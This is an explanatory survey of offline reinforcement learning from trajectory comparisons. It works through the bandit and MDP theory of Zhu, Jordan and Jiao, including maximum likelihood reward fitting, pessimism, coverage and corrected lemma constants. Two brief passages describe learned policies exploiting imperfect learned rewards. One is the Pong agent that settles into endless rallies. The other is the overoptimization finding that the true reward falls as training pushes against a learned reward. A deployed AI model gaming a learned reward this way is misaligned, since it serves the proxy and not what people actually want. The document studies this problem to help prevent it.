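# Offline learning from trajectory comparisons: from contextual bandits to Markov decision processes

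## What is learned when people compare whole trajectories?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, numbers that measure how good each action was. For many tasks, nobody can specify those numbers. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead. A person picks the better of two attempts at a task, and an algorithm infers from many such choices what the person values and how to act accordingly. In the offline version, all the attempts and choices are collected before learning starts, and no more can be added. The theory of the offline version dates only from 2023. It starts with decisions that take a single step and extends to decisions that take many, which raise additional problems.

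Suppose two videos show a robot arm trying to put a cup on a shelf. In the first, the arm grips the cup on the first try, carries it smoothly across the table and drops it just short of the shelf. In the second, the arm misses the cup twice, grips it on the third try and sets it upright on the shelf. Most people would easily pick the second video. They would find it much harder to score every moment of both videos from 0 to 10, because they would have to decide how many points to deduct for a missed grasp and whether a smooth carry deserves any credit when the cup ends up broken.

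Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that progress labels are easy to produce for an expert robot demonstration, where progress can be set to rise in a straight line from 0 to 1, but are ill-defined and expensive for failed attempts, in which progress goes up and down. They therefore trained their reward model, a network that outputs rewards for robot videos, partly on comparisons between whole runs. They generated the comparison labels with simple rules, such as ranking an expert run above a failed run at the same task, so their results are evidence that comparisons are useful but provide little evidence about human judgement. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists current methods in which a vision-language model makes the comparisons as well as methods in which people do.

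In the best-known study with human judges, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied themselves in under an hour. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for this behaviour by hand. The paper also reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks.

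### Bandits, decision processes and policies

The simplest setting is the contextual bandit, a decision problem with one step. The learner sees a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses chatbot training as its example. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and a person who ranks two responses looks only at the current prompt.

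An episode of a Markov decision process (MDP) lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. The first state s₁ is drawn from a fixed distribution. At step h, the learner is in state s_h, takes action a_h and earns a reward r_h(s_h, a_h) between 0 and 1. The next state is then drawn from a transition distribution that depends only on the current state and action. When H = 1, there is no next state, and the MDP is a contextual bandit.

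A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions

τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H),

and the return of that trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it:

R(τ) = r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H).

Because transitions can be random, the same policy can produce a good trajectory on one run and a poor one on the next. The standard measure of a policy is therefore its expected return J(π), the average return over all the trajectories it might produce. If π⋆ is the best policy and π̂ is the learned policy, the sub-optimality of π̂ is J(π⋆) − J(π̂), and the goal is to keep this difference small. Expected return is calculated from the true rewards, which the learner never observes.

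The learner observes offline data, a fixed dataset collected beforehand. Here the dataset consists of n pairs of trajectories, each labelled with the one the person picked. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in those trajectories. It might be an earlier version of the robot's software, a human operator or a mixture of several sources, and it may not have been any good. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow the two trajectories in a pair to come from different distributions. They argue that the offline setting suits human feedback particularly well because such feedback is slow and costly to obtain. The setting also fits many records that already exist. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, mention datasets that show only whether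 a patient recovered, whether a checker accepted a proof, or which of two completed trajectories a person preferred.

Zhu and colleagues draw one start state and let both trajectories begin there. This matters because, if the start states differ, a person may prefer a trajectory because it had an easier beginning and not because the robot acted better, and the label does not show which. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, knew of no algorithm that could deal with this in practice. Christiano and colleagues still got good results when they compared clips with different beginnings, though they concede that this makes the choices harder to interpret.

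### From two actions to two trajectories

People are not perfectly consistent, so the theory needs a model of how a choice depends on the rewards. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, which goes back to work by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 on paired comparisons. For two actions a and a′ in the same state s, it reads

P(person picks a over a′) = exp(r(s, a)) / [exp(r(s, a)) + exp(r(s, a′))].

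Dividing through by the numerator gives σ(r(s, a) − r(s, a′)), so the probability depends only on the difference in reward. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either action. A difference of 1 gives about a 73% chance that the person picks the better action, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' Elo scores predicts how often the stronger one wins.

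For two trajectories τ and τ′ the formula keeps its shape, and the return takes the place of the reward:

P(person picks τ over τ′) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + exp(R(τ′))] = σ(R(τ) − R(τ′)).

Where the exponent held one reward, it now holds a sum of H rewards. (Zhu and colleagues print the sum from step 0 to step H; Zhan and colleagues count from 1 to H, as the formulas here do.)

The model treats the person as indifferent to when something good happens within a trajectory, since the sum weights all steps equally. It also implies that the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in return grows. Real raters sometimes press the wrong button however large the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed in their algorithm a 10% chance that an answer is random. The absolute level of reward cannot be learned under this model, because adding the same constant to every reward at a given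 step raises both returns equally and leaves every choice probability unchanged. This does not matter for choosing a policy, because the ranking of policies does not change either.

### What the sum changes

Replacing r by R looks like a small edit. It has three consequences, and most of the theory is about them.

In a bandit, the label refers only to the two actions shown, but when people compare whole trajectories, one bit of feedback must inform H rewards. In the cup example, a vote for the second video is equally consistent with a high value on the final placement, a low value on the smooth carry, or almost no penalty for missed grasps. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem and see it as a trade-off for making the judge's work easier. A person who compares single actions has to foresee where each would lead, whereas a person who compares full trajectories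 can look at the outcome, which is arguably the least demanding kind of judgement. The algorithm then has to work out which steps were responsible. Christiano and colleagues saw this trade-off in their own data, where longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Theorists have studied the trade-off ever since, and Ren and Xie's 2026 paper centers on how much is lost when one label for the whole trajectory replaces H separate reward observations.

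In a Markov decision process, the policy also influences which states occur. A chatbot in the bandit setting gets its prompts from the same distribution whatever it answered before, so rating a policy only requires averaging the estimated reward over those prompts. A robot that grips a cup by the rim will soon face a tilted cup, while one that grips it by the handle may never see that state. Rating the robot's policy therefore requires both an estimate of the reward and the policy's occupancy measure, which is the expected number of visits to each state.

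The two problems can combine badly. Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their method in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early comparisons had not covered, and the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally needs to be given throughout learning, not just once at the start. This is a serious warning for offline learning, although the experiment was not quite the offline problem, since the agent could keep playing and only the labels were fixed. The method also used the learned reward without correcting for its uncertainty, whereas later offline methods penalize whatever the data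 support poorly.

Lastly, the data must be informative about a whole course of action, whereas in a bandit it is roughly enough for the comparisons to be informative about the good action in each state. With two actions available at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ possible action sequences, a little over a million. A dataset of ten thousand recordings could contain every individual step many times and still not contain the best sequence. Even frequent steps can be uninformative if they always occur together. If a firm grip and a smooth lift never occur without each other, the labels can be used to estimate their combined value but not how much each contributes. A learned policy that grips the cup but never lifts it could then look much better than it is. The question of coverage is whether the recordings must contain whole trajectories like those of a good policy, or only the steps that make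 them up.

### From robot rankings to offline guarantees

Learning sequential behaviour from rankings took shape around 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot demonstrates a candidate policy and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The algorithm learns to estimate a policy's return from these rankings, and the robot uses the estimate to build new candidates. This repeats until the behaviour is satisfactory. The experiments were small; one used a single robot in a maze, another two interacting robots. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) explained the motive using swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly design a reward function or demonstrate the target behaviour, but can often still rank what the robots do. In parallel, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) made an early attempt to combine reinforcement learning with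 preference learning, the study of how to predict rankings from comparisons. Fürnkranz et al. (2012) set out a formal framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Two publications from 2017 mark the end of this early period. Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-coded features of earlier work with neural networks, and their agents learned Atari games and simulated locomotion with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. Wirth and colleagues, including Akrour and Fürnkranz, surveyed the existing methods, put them into one framework, and criticized most publications for not stating the assumptions their algorithms depend on. In most of the methods the survey covers, the expert and the algorithm take turns. It mentions the offline case briefly, as a single pass through the same cycle with the trajectories and preferences already available.

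*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) describes the field up to then as mostly applied or experimental, with sparse theoretical guarantees. It credits Novoseller and co-authors (2019) with the first attempt to analyse regret, the total return a learner gives up while still learning, and discusses an analysis by Xu and co-authors (2020) of how many samples suffice to find a nearly best policy. In the model *Dueling RL* studies, the learner picks two policies in every round, runs both, and receives one bit indicating which trajectory won. The probability of winning is a logistic function of a score that is linear in known features of the trajectory. Those features need not be sums over steps, so the score can depend on the trajectory as a whole, and the best policy may then have to remember what happened earlier in the episode.

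All of this theory is online, so a learner that is unsure about some behaviour can fill the gap in its data by trying the behaviour and asking for a comparison. A learner with a fixed dataset can't do this, and a proof has to deal with whatever gaps the behaviour policy left. Zhu and colleagues gave the first guarantees for this case in January 2023. When Zhan and colleagues took up the problem later that year, they knew of no other earlier work with guarantees. The success of ChatGPT was a large part of the motivation, which explains why Zhu and colleagues treat the contextual bandit before the MDP. In the bandit, they estimate the reward by maximum likelihood and then choose a policy cautiously. They then apply the same estimator to trajectories in an MDP.

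## How does the single-step method work?

In Zhu and colleagues' bandit method, choosing the policy is harder than fitting the reward, because a reward function that predicts the recorded choices well can still lead to a bad decision.

### Fitting a linear reward

Each of the n data points consists of a state s_i, two actions a_i and a_i′, and a label y_i, which equals 1 if the person picked a_i and 0 if the person picked a_i′. The reward is a weighted sum of known features:

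r_θ(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a).

Here φ(s, a) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe the action in its state, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. The features of a chatbot's answer might record its length, its politeness and whether it is correct. In a real language model, they usually come from the network with its last layer removed, so fitting θ means training a new last layer. The theory treats the features as fixed, whereas the training of InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that serves as the paper's practical example, could keep adjusting them while fitting the reward.

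Zhu and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than L and that the true weight vector θ⋆ is no longer than B. They also require the weights to sum to zero. When every action has its own weight, this fixes the absolute level of reward, which the choices do not determine.

With a linear reward, the BTL model becomes

P(y_i = 1) = σ(θ⋆ᵀx_i), where x_i = φ(s_i, a_i) − φ(s_i, a_i′).

The vector x_i is the difference between the two answers' features. If the answers are equally long, the length entry of x_i is zero, so the label carries no information about how much people care about length.

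The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), written θ̂, is the permitted θ that minimizes

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) · sum over i of [y_i log σ(θᵀx_i) + (1 − y_i) log σ(−θᵀx_i)].

This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. The function ℓ is convex, so a standard solver will not get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

### Why the slope of the curve matters

A comparison is informative only if a change in the rewards would noticeably change the person's choice. When the reward gap grows from 0 to 1, the chance of picking the better action rises from 50% to 73%, and a few dozen labels are enough to notice the change. When the gap grows from 6 to 7, the chance rises from 99.75% to 99.91%, and it takes thousands of labels to tell the two apart. The slope of the logistic curve measures this sensitivity:

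σ′(x) = 1/(2 + exp(x) + exp(−x)).

The slope is largest at x = 0, where it equals 1/4, and falls towards zero on both sides. Two feature vectors of length at most L differ by a vector of length at most 2L, so θᵀx_i always lies between −2LB and 2LB, and the slope is smallest at the ends of this range. The slope constant κ is one divided by that smallest slope:

κ = 2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB).

κ grows quickly with LB, from about 9.5 at LB = 1 to about 57 at LB = 2 and about 405 at LB = 3. (The published statement of Lemma 3.1 has LB in the exponents, but the correct value is 2LB, as derived in its proof.) In a trajectory comparison, the gap is a sum over H steps, so κ can be much larger.

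### How far the estimate can be from the truth

How precisely the data determine θ depends on which feature differences they contain. The covariance matrix

Σ = (1/n)(x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ)

records this. For any direction u, the number uᵀΣu is the average of (uᵀx_i)², so it is large if the compared actions often differed a lot in that direction and zero if they never did. The distance in the error bound uses Σ as a weight. For a matrix M, write ‖u‖_M = √(uᵀMu).

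Lemma 3.1 states that, for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ β, where β = C · √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).

C is a universal constant, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that makes the matrix invertible even if the data miss some directions.

The proof compares the noise in the labels with the curvature of ℓ. The gradient of ℓ at θ⋆ is not zero, because people's choices are random. Each comparison contributes (σ(θ⋆ᵀx_i) − y_i)x_i/n to the gradient. These contributions have mean zero and largely cancel, so after scaling by Σ the gradient has a size of about √(d/n). The more sharply ℓ curves, the less this noise can move its minimum away from θ⋆. The matrix of second derivatives is the average of σ′(θᵀx_i)x_ix_iᵀ, which is at least Σ/κ. Noise of size √(d/n) and curvature of at least 1/κ give an error of about κ√(d/n). The term λB² covers directions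 without data, where the error is limited only because neither θ̂ nor θ⋆ is longer than B.

Shah and co-authors (2015) proved a similar bound for the case where every action has its own weight, and Zhu and colleagues extended it to arbitrary features. For a fixed κ, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the error. Because the distance is weighted, a large error in a direction that few comparisons tested adds very little to ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ, so the lemma can hold even when some entries of θ̂ are badly wrong.

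### Pessimism and the reference vector

The confidence ellipsoid is the set of all θ whose distance from θ̂ in this norm is at most β. It contains θ⋆ with probability at least 1 − δ. It is narrower in directions that more comparisons tested.

Let φ(π) be the average of φ(s, π(s)) over states drawn from ρ, the distribution of states. Under the weights θ, the policy π has expected reward θᵀφ(π). Pessimistic MLE, which is Algorithm 1 in the paper, rates each policy by the lowest expected reward that any θ in the ellipsoid assigns to it, and then picks the policy with the highest rating. The lowest value of a linear function on an ellipsoid has a closed form, so the rating is

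θ̂ᵀφ(π) − β‖φ(π)‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

The rating is the estimated value minus a penalty. Because the penalty uses the inverse of Σ + λI, it is large for policies whose features point in directions that the data covers poorly. The formula ignores the limit B on the length of θ, which can only lower the rating. The penalty applies to the policy's average feature vector, so the highest-rated policy generally can't be found by choosing an action for each state separately.

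Offline reinforcement learning with directly observed rewards relies on the same idea. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it with a single-state bandit, where only coverage of the best arm matters. Comparisons are harder to learn from because they reveal only differences in reward.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one state and two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The two feature vectors differ by (0, 1), so Σ has a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. Comparisons can't reveal the weight of the first feature, but no decision depends on it, since both actions have the same value for that feature. The penalty is still large. For the action (1, 1), the norm in the penalty is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which is about 10 when λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ approaches 0.

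The remedy is to subtract a fixed reference vector v from all the feature vectors. With v = (1, 0), the action (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), and its norm falls to 1/√(1 + λ), which is less than 1. For any given θ, subtracting v lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so the true ranking stays the same. Only the penalty changes, and it now reflects uncertainty about how much better a policy is than a baseline. The paper's rule of thumb is to use the feature vector that occurs most often in the data. The rating becomes

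Ĵ(π) = θ̂ᵀ(φ(π) − v) − β‖φ(π) − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 3.2 bounds the sub-optimality of the pessimistic policy π̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ β‖φ(π⋆) − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

Let J_v(π) = θ⋆ᵀ(φ(π) − v), which is the true value of π minus a constant. The proof then takes three lines:

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J_v(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J_v(π̂)]

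≤ J_v(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)

≤ 2β‖φ(π⋆) − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

The second line drops two bracketed terms that cannot be positive. Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero because π̂ has the highest rating. Ĵ(π̂) − J_v(π̂) is at most zero whenever the ellipsoid contains θ⋆, because Ĵ is based on the worst case in the ellipsoid. The remaining term is the amount by which the rating undervalues the best policy. It consists of the penalty and the estimation error, each of which is at most β times the norm.

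The bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, π⋆, and not on how well they cover π̂, which nobody knows in advance. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π⋆, so if the data cover π⋆ poorly but a fairly good policy well, π̂ will be nearly as good as that policy.

Without the penalty, this argument does not hold for the learned policy. A greedy policy maximizes the estimated value, so it tends to choose actions whose value θ̂ overestimates, and the overestimate can be large where data are scarce.

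When Σ is invertible, λ can be zero. Otherwise, setting λ to κ²(d + log(1/δ))/(B²n) makes the two terms under the root in β equal, which increases β by only a constant factor. λ can also be zero in a one-state bandit where each action has its own weight, if the comparisons link all the actions. For example, if people compared A with B and B with C, the data also determine the difference between A and C.

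### How the plain MLE fails

Theorem 3.9 shows that the penalty is sometimes essential. The proof uses one state and four actions, with θ⋆ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. The last column of the table gives the norm in the pessimistic penalty for v = 0 as λ approaches 0.

| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Norm in the penalty |
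|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | θ̂₁ + θ̂₂ | about √n |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | θ̂₁ | √n |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | θ̂₂ | about 1 |

The best action is a₄. Only the single comparison of a₂ with a₃ provides information about θ₁, so more comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not help. In the comparison of a₂ with a₃, the person picks the worse action, a₂, with probability σ(−1), about 27%. When that happens, the MLE typically makes θ̂₁ positive, although the true value is −1. A positive θ̂₁ ranks a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃, so the greedy policy chooses a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1 compared with a₄. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. One step in their printed proof requires n above 500, but that step controls θ̂₂, which has little effect on the outcome once θ̂₁ is positive.

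Lemma 3.1 still holds in this example. Only one of the n comparisons tests the first feature, so an error of 1 in θ̂₁ adds only about 1/√n to the weighted distance. The estimate therefore converges in that distance as n grows, but the policy stays bad.

Pessimism avoids the mistake because the penalty for a₄ shrinks like 1/√n, while the penalties for a₁ and a₂ stay large however much data arrives. Those two penalties don't shrink because the norms for a₁ and a₂ grow like √n, as fast as β shrinks. No comparison in the dataset includes a₄, but the data still gives an accurate estimate of its advantage over a₃, because a₄ differs from a₃ in exactly the way a₁ differs from a₂. Coverage in this theory applies to feature differences, so an action can be well covered without appearing in the data.

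Zhu and colleagues also simulated this bandit with n between 10 and 500, repeating each sample size 100 times. The MLE's weighted error shrank but its policy stayed poor, while the loss of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero. The simulation uses the same artificial data as the proof, so it confirms the calculation but doesn't show how often real datasets have such gaps. It also doesn't show how to set β in practice. Here L = √2 and B = 2, so κ is about 290. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, β would not fall below 0.1 until n reached about 50 million, and until then the algorithm would choose the safe action a₃. The algorithm succeeded with at most 500 comparisons, which suggests that the simulation used a much smaller penalty than the one in the theorem.

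There is evidence of a related problem in larger systems. Zhu and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy is trained harder against a learned reward. We would expect this pattern if training drifts towards answers that the learned reward overrates, though it does not prove that thin coverage is the only cause.

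### How much room for improvement is left

Theorem 3.10 gives a limit that applies to every algorithm. It considers all bandit problems in which the norm ‖φ(π⋆)‖_{Σ⁻¹} is at most some number Λ. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n at least a constant times dΛ², there are features for which every algorithm has, on at least one of these problems, a sub-optimality of at least

C · Λ · √(d/n).

The construction has d/3 states with three actions each. In every state, a₁ is either slightly better or slightly worse than a₂. Almost all comparisons are between a₂ and a₃, and only a fraction 2/Λ² are between a₁ and a₃. If the gap between a₁ and a₂ is about Λ√(d/n), there are too few comparisons involving a₁ to tell reliably which of the two is better, so any algorithm will choose wrongly in a sizeable share of the states.

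Pessimistic MLE therefore has the best possible dependence on n, d and Λ, up to constants. But κ appears only in the upper bound, so the theorem leaves open whether the flat parts of the curve make learning harder or the dependence on κ comes from the proof. Recent online results suggest that much of this dependence comes from the proof. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) study a learner that picks its own pairs to compare. They obtain regret bounds without the unfavourable dependence on κ and argue that preferences can be as statistically efficient as directly observed rewards. However, these bounds do not directly apply to a fixed dataset.

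### What has changed since 2025

Newer work has mainly clarified when explicit pessimism is necessary. Practical systems such as InstructGPT rarely maximize the learned reward alone. They also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model before this stage of training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse the objective

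expected reward − (1/η) · KL(π, π₀),

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two policies differ, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy for this objective makes no action more than exp(η) times as likely as π₀ does. A single misleading vote for a rare action can then do only limited damage. Wu and colleagues prove that a policy computed directly from the MLE comes within ε of the optimum after a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, if the data cover the reference policy. Theorem 3.2 needs a number proportional to 1/ε², but for the unpenalized objective.

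The new result includes a factor of 6η · exp(2η + 1), which is about 120 for η = 1 and 1.8 million for η = 5. The result is consistent with the four-action example, because a very large η brings back pure reward maximization and makes the guarantee useless. Wu and colleagues ran experiments only for the online version. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes a method that uses pessimistic reward estimates to keep the 1/ε rate while making the dependence on η polynomial instead of exponential. That paper's own proof also relies on pessimism, but for a version of the penalty with the KL divergence reversed.

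Chen and Tan, in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, keep the original objective but do not use pessimism. To compare two actions, their algorithm writes the feature difference between them as a weighted combination of feature differences from pairs that people judged. It chooses the weights to keep the variance low, then uses them to combine the observed win rates. For a fixed problem, the expected loss eventually falls exponentially in n, at a rate that depends on how close the best actions are to the alternatives and how precisely the data determine those gaps. A matching lower bound shows that this dependence is unavoidable.

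The condition is that every difference between two actions in the same state must be a combination of judged differences. The four-action bandit satisfies it, but only 1/n of the comparisons test θ₁, a share that shrinks as the dataset grows. The problem's difficulty therefore grows as fast as n, and the exponential bound never becomes small. Chen and Tan also prove that if the condition fails, no algorithm can succeed on every θ. Even then, pessimism protects the learner whenever the best action is well covered.

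All of these methods still need coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound, in terms of coverage and dimension, for every method that learns only from comparisons sampled from a fixed policy. The bound applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function.

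## How is a reward estimated from trajectory comparisons?

The bandit estimator also works for trajectories. The only change is to replace the features of a single action with the sum of the features along a whole trajectory. The computation is still a logistic regression, but it is harder to determine which rewards can be distinguished using the labels.

### The likelihood and the covariance

The reward at each step is r_θ(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a), as before. Adding up the steps gives the return

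R_θ(τ) = θᵀφ(τ), where φ(τ) = φ(s₁, a₁) + φ(s₂, a₂) + … + φ(s_H, a_H).

For the i-th pair, τ_i and τ_i′, the feature difference is x_i = φ(τ_i) − φ(τ_i′), and the BTL model becomes

P(y_i = 1) = σ(θ⋆ᵀx_i).

The MLE minimizes the same loss ℓ as in the bandit, but with the new x_i. This reduces each pair of H-step recordings to d numbers. If both videos of the robot arm contain exactly one missed grasp, the entry for missed grasps in x_i is zero, even if one miss came at the start and the other at the end. The label for that pair therefore carries no information about how bad a missed grasp is.

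The covariance matrix also keeps its form:

Σ = (1/n)(x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ).

Each x_i is now a sum of H differences, one per step. The formula for Σ squares this sum rather than each difference, so differences at separate steps can cancel. If a person labelled each step separately, every step would add its own term to Σ and the differences could not cancel.

### A two-step example

Suppose an episode has two steps, with one state at each step and two actions, L and R. The parameter is θ = (a, b), where a and b are the extra rewards for choosing L over R at steps 1 and 2, respectively. At step 1, L has the features (1/2, 0) and R has (−1/2, 0). At step 2, L has (0, 1/2) and R has (0, −1/2). The four possible trajectories are LL, LR, RL and RR.

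| Trajectories compared | Feature difference | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|
| LL and RR | (1, 1) | a + b |
| LR and RL | (1, −1) | a − b |
| LL and RL, or LR and RR | (1, 0) | a |
| LL and LR, or RL and RR | (0, 1) | b |

Let the true values be a = 1 and b = −0.5, and suppose the dataset contains only comparisons of LL with RR. A person picks LL with probability σ(0.5), about 62%. If LL wins 62 of 100 comparisons, the MLE solves σ(a + b) = 0.62, which gives a + b ≈ 0.49. Every point on that line fits the labels equally well, but the best trajectory is LR at (1, −0.51), RL at (−0.51, 1) and LL at (0.245, 0.245). When several parameters fit equally well, Zhu and colleagues let the algorithm return any of them.

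Adding 100 comparisons of LR with RL gives a second equation. A person picks LR with probability σ(1.5), or about 82%, and if LR wins 82 of the comparisons, then a − b ≈ 1.52. Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 1.00 and b ≈ −0.51, close to the true values.

Each label in this dataset compares whole trajectories, but together the labels determine the reward at each step. The estimator handles the credit assignment problem by using labels on pairs that combine the steps in different ways, because a single label is not enough to divide a return among the steps that produced it. To determine d weights, the dataset needs at least d linearly independent feature differences, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others.

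Which pairs are useful also depends on the features. Suppose we assumed that L has the same advantage at both steps and used a single weight for it. The feature difference would then be 2 between LL and RR, which is enough to estimate the weight, but 0 between LR and RL, so those pairs would be useless. Sharing weights across steps reduces the data needed, but if the assumption is wrong, the fitted reward will be wrong at both steps.

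### The error bound

Lemma 5.1 of Zhu and colleagues extends their bandit bound to trajectories. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ β, where β = C · √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).

L and B are again the largest possible lengths of φ(s, a) and θ. The slope constant is now

κ = 2 + exp(2HLB) + exp(−2HLB).

When H = 1, this is the bandit result.

The published versions of the lemma disagree about κ, and the discrepancy matters because κ is where the horizon enters. One copy of the paper by Zhu and colleagues gives the smallest slope as 1/(2 + exp(−2HLB)), without the growing term exp(2HLB). The correct value follows from the range of θᵀx_i. Each φ(τ) is a sum of H vectors of length at most L, so its length is at most HL, and the difference of two such sums has length at most 2HL. Multiplying by a θ of length at most B gives a number between −2HLB and 2HLB. The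 slope of the logistic curve is smallest at the ends of this range, where it equals

1/(2 + exp(2HLB) + exp(−2HLB)).

Version 5 of the paper, dated 8 February 2024, gives this full expression in the lemma, and the proof in Appendix B.7 uses it even in the copy whose lemma lacks the term. The shorter expression can't be right because it always lies between 1/3 and 1/2, while the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds 1/4. It would also keep κ below 3 for any number of steps, so a long horizon would seem to add no difficulty. With the full expression and LB = 1, κ is about 57 for two steps, 22,000 for five and 485 million for ten.

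These figures are worst cases. In the two-step example, L = 1/2 and H = 2, so the formula allows feature differences of length up to 2, but the longest that occurs has length √2.

The lemma's second, less serious error is that it has d · log(1/δ) where the proof gives d + log(1/δ). With d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the product is about 46 and the sum about 15. The printed bound is therefore looser than necessary, but for small δ it still holds up to a constant. The lemma also bounds the features in the infinity norm, whereas the derivation above needs their Euclidean length to be at most L.

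### Why the bound holds

The proof is a more detailed version of the bandit argument, which compared the noise in the labels with the curvature of the loss. The error is denoted Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆.

As in the bandit, the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ is at least Σ/κ for every permitted θ. It follows that

ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ⋆) + ∇ℓ(θ⋆)ᵀΔ + ‖Δ‖²_Σ/(2κ),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient. Since θ̂ minimizes the loss, ℓ(θ̂) is no larger than ℓ(θ⋆). Rearranging and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

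‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ 2κ · G · ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI}, where G = ‖∇ℓ(θ⋆)‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

The next step is to show that G is small. The gradient at the true parameter is

∇ℓ(θ⋆) = −(1/n)(V₁x₁ + V₂x₂ + … + V_nx_n), where V_i = y_i − σ(θ⋆ᵀx_i).

V_i is the difference between the label and its probability. It has mean zero, lies between −1 and 1, and is independent of the other pairs. Collecting these numbers in a vector V gives G² = VᵀMV, where

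M = X(Σ + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ/n²

and X is the matrix with the feature differences as its rows. The trace of M, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is at most d/n, and no single eigenvalue exceeds 1/n. The trace bounds the average size of G², while the largest eigenvalue limits how far G² is likely to rise above its average. A concentration inequality by Hsu and co-authors (2012) combines the two facts. With probability at least 1 − δ, G² is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. The two terms add because d comes from the trace and log(1/δ) from the largest eigenvalue.

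Neither θ̂ nor θ⋆ is longer than B, so Δ is no longer than 2B, and switching from Σ to Σ + λI adds at most 4λB² to the squared error. This leaves

‖Δ‖²_{Σ+λI} ≤ 2κG‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} + 4λB²,

and solving for the error gives ‖Δ‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ 2κG + 2B√λ. Since √x + √y is never more than √2 · √(x + y), the right-hand side is at most a constant times √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²), which is the bound in the lemma.

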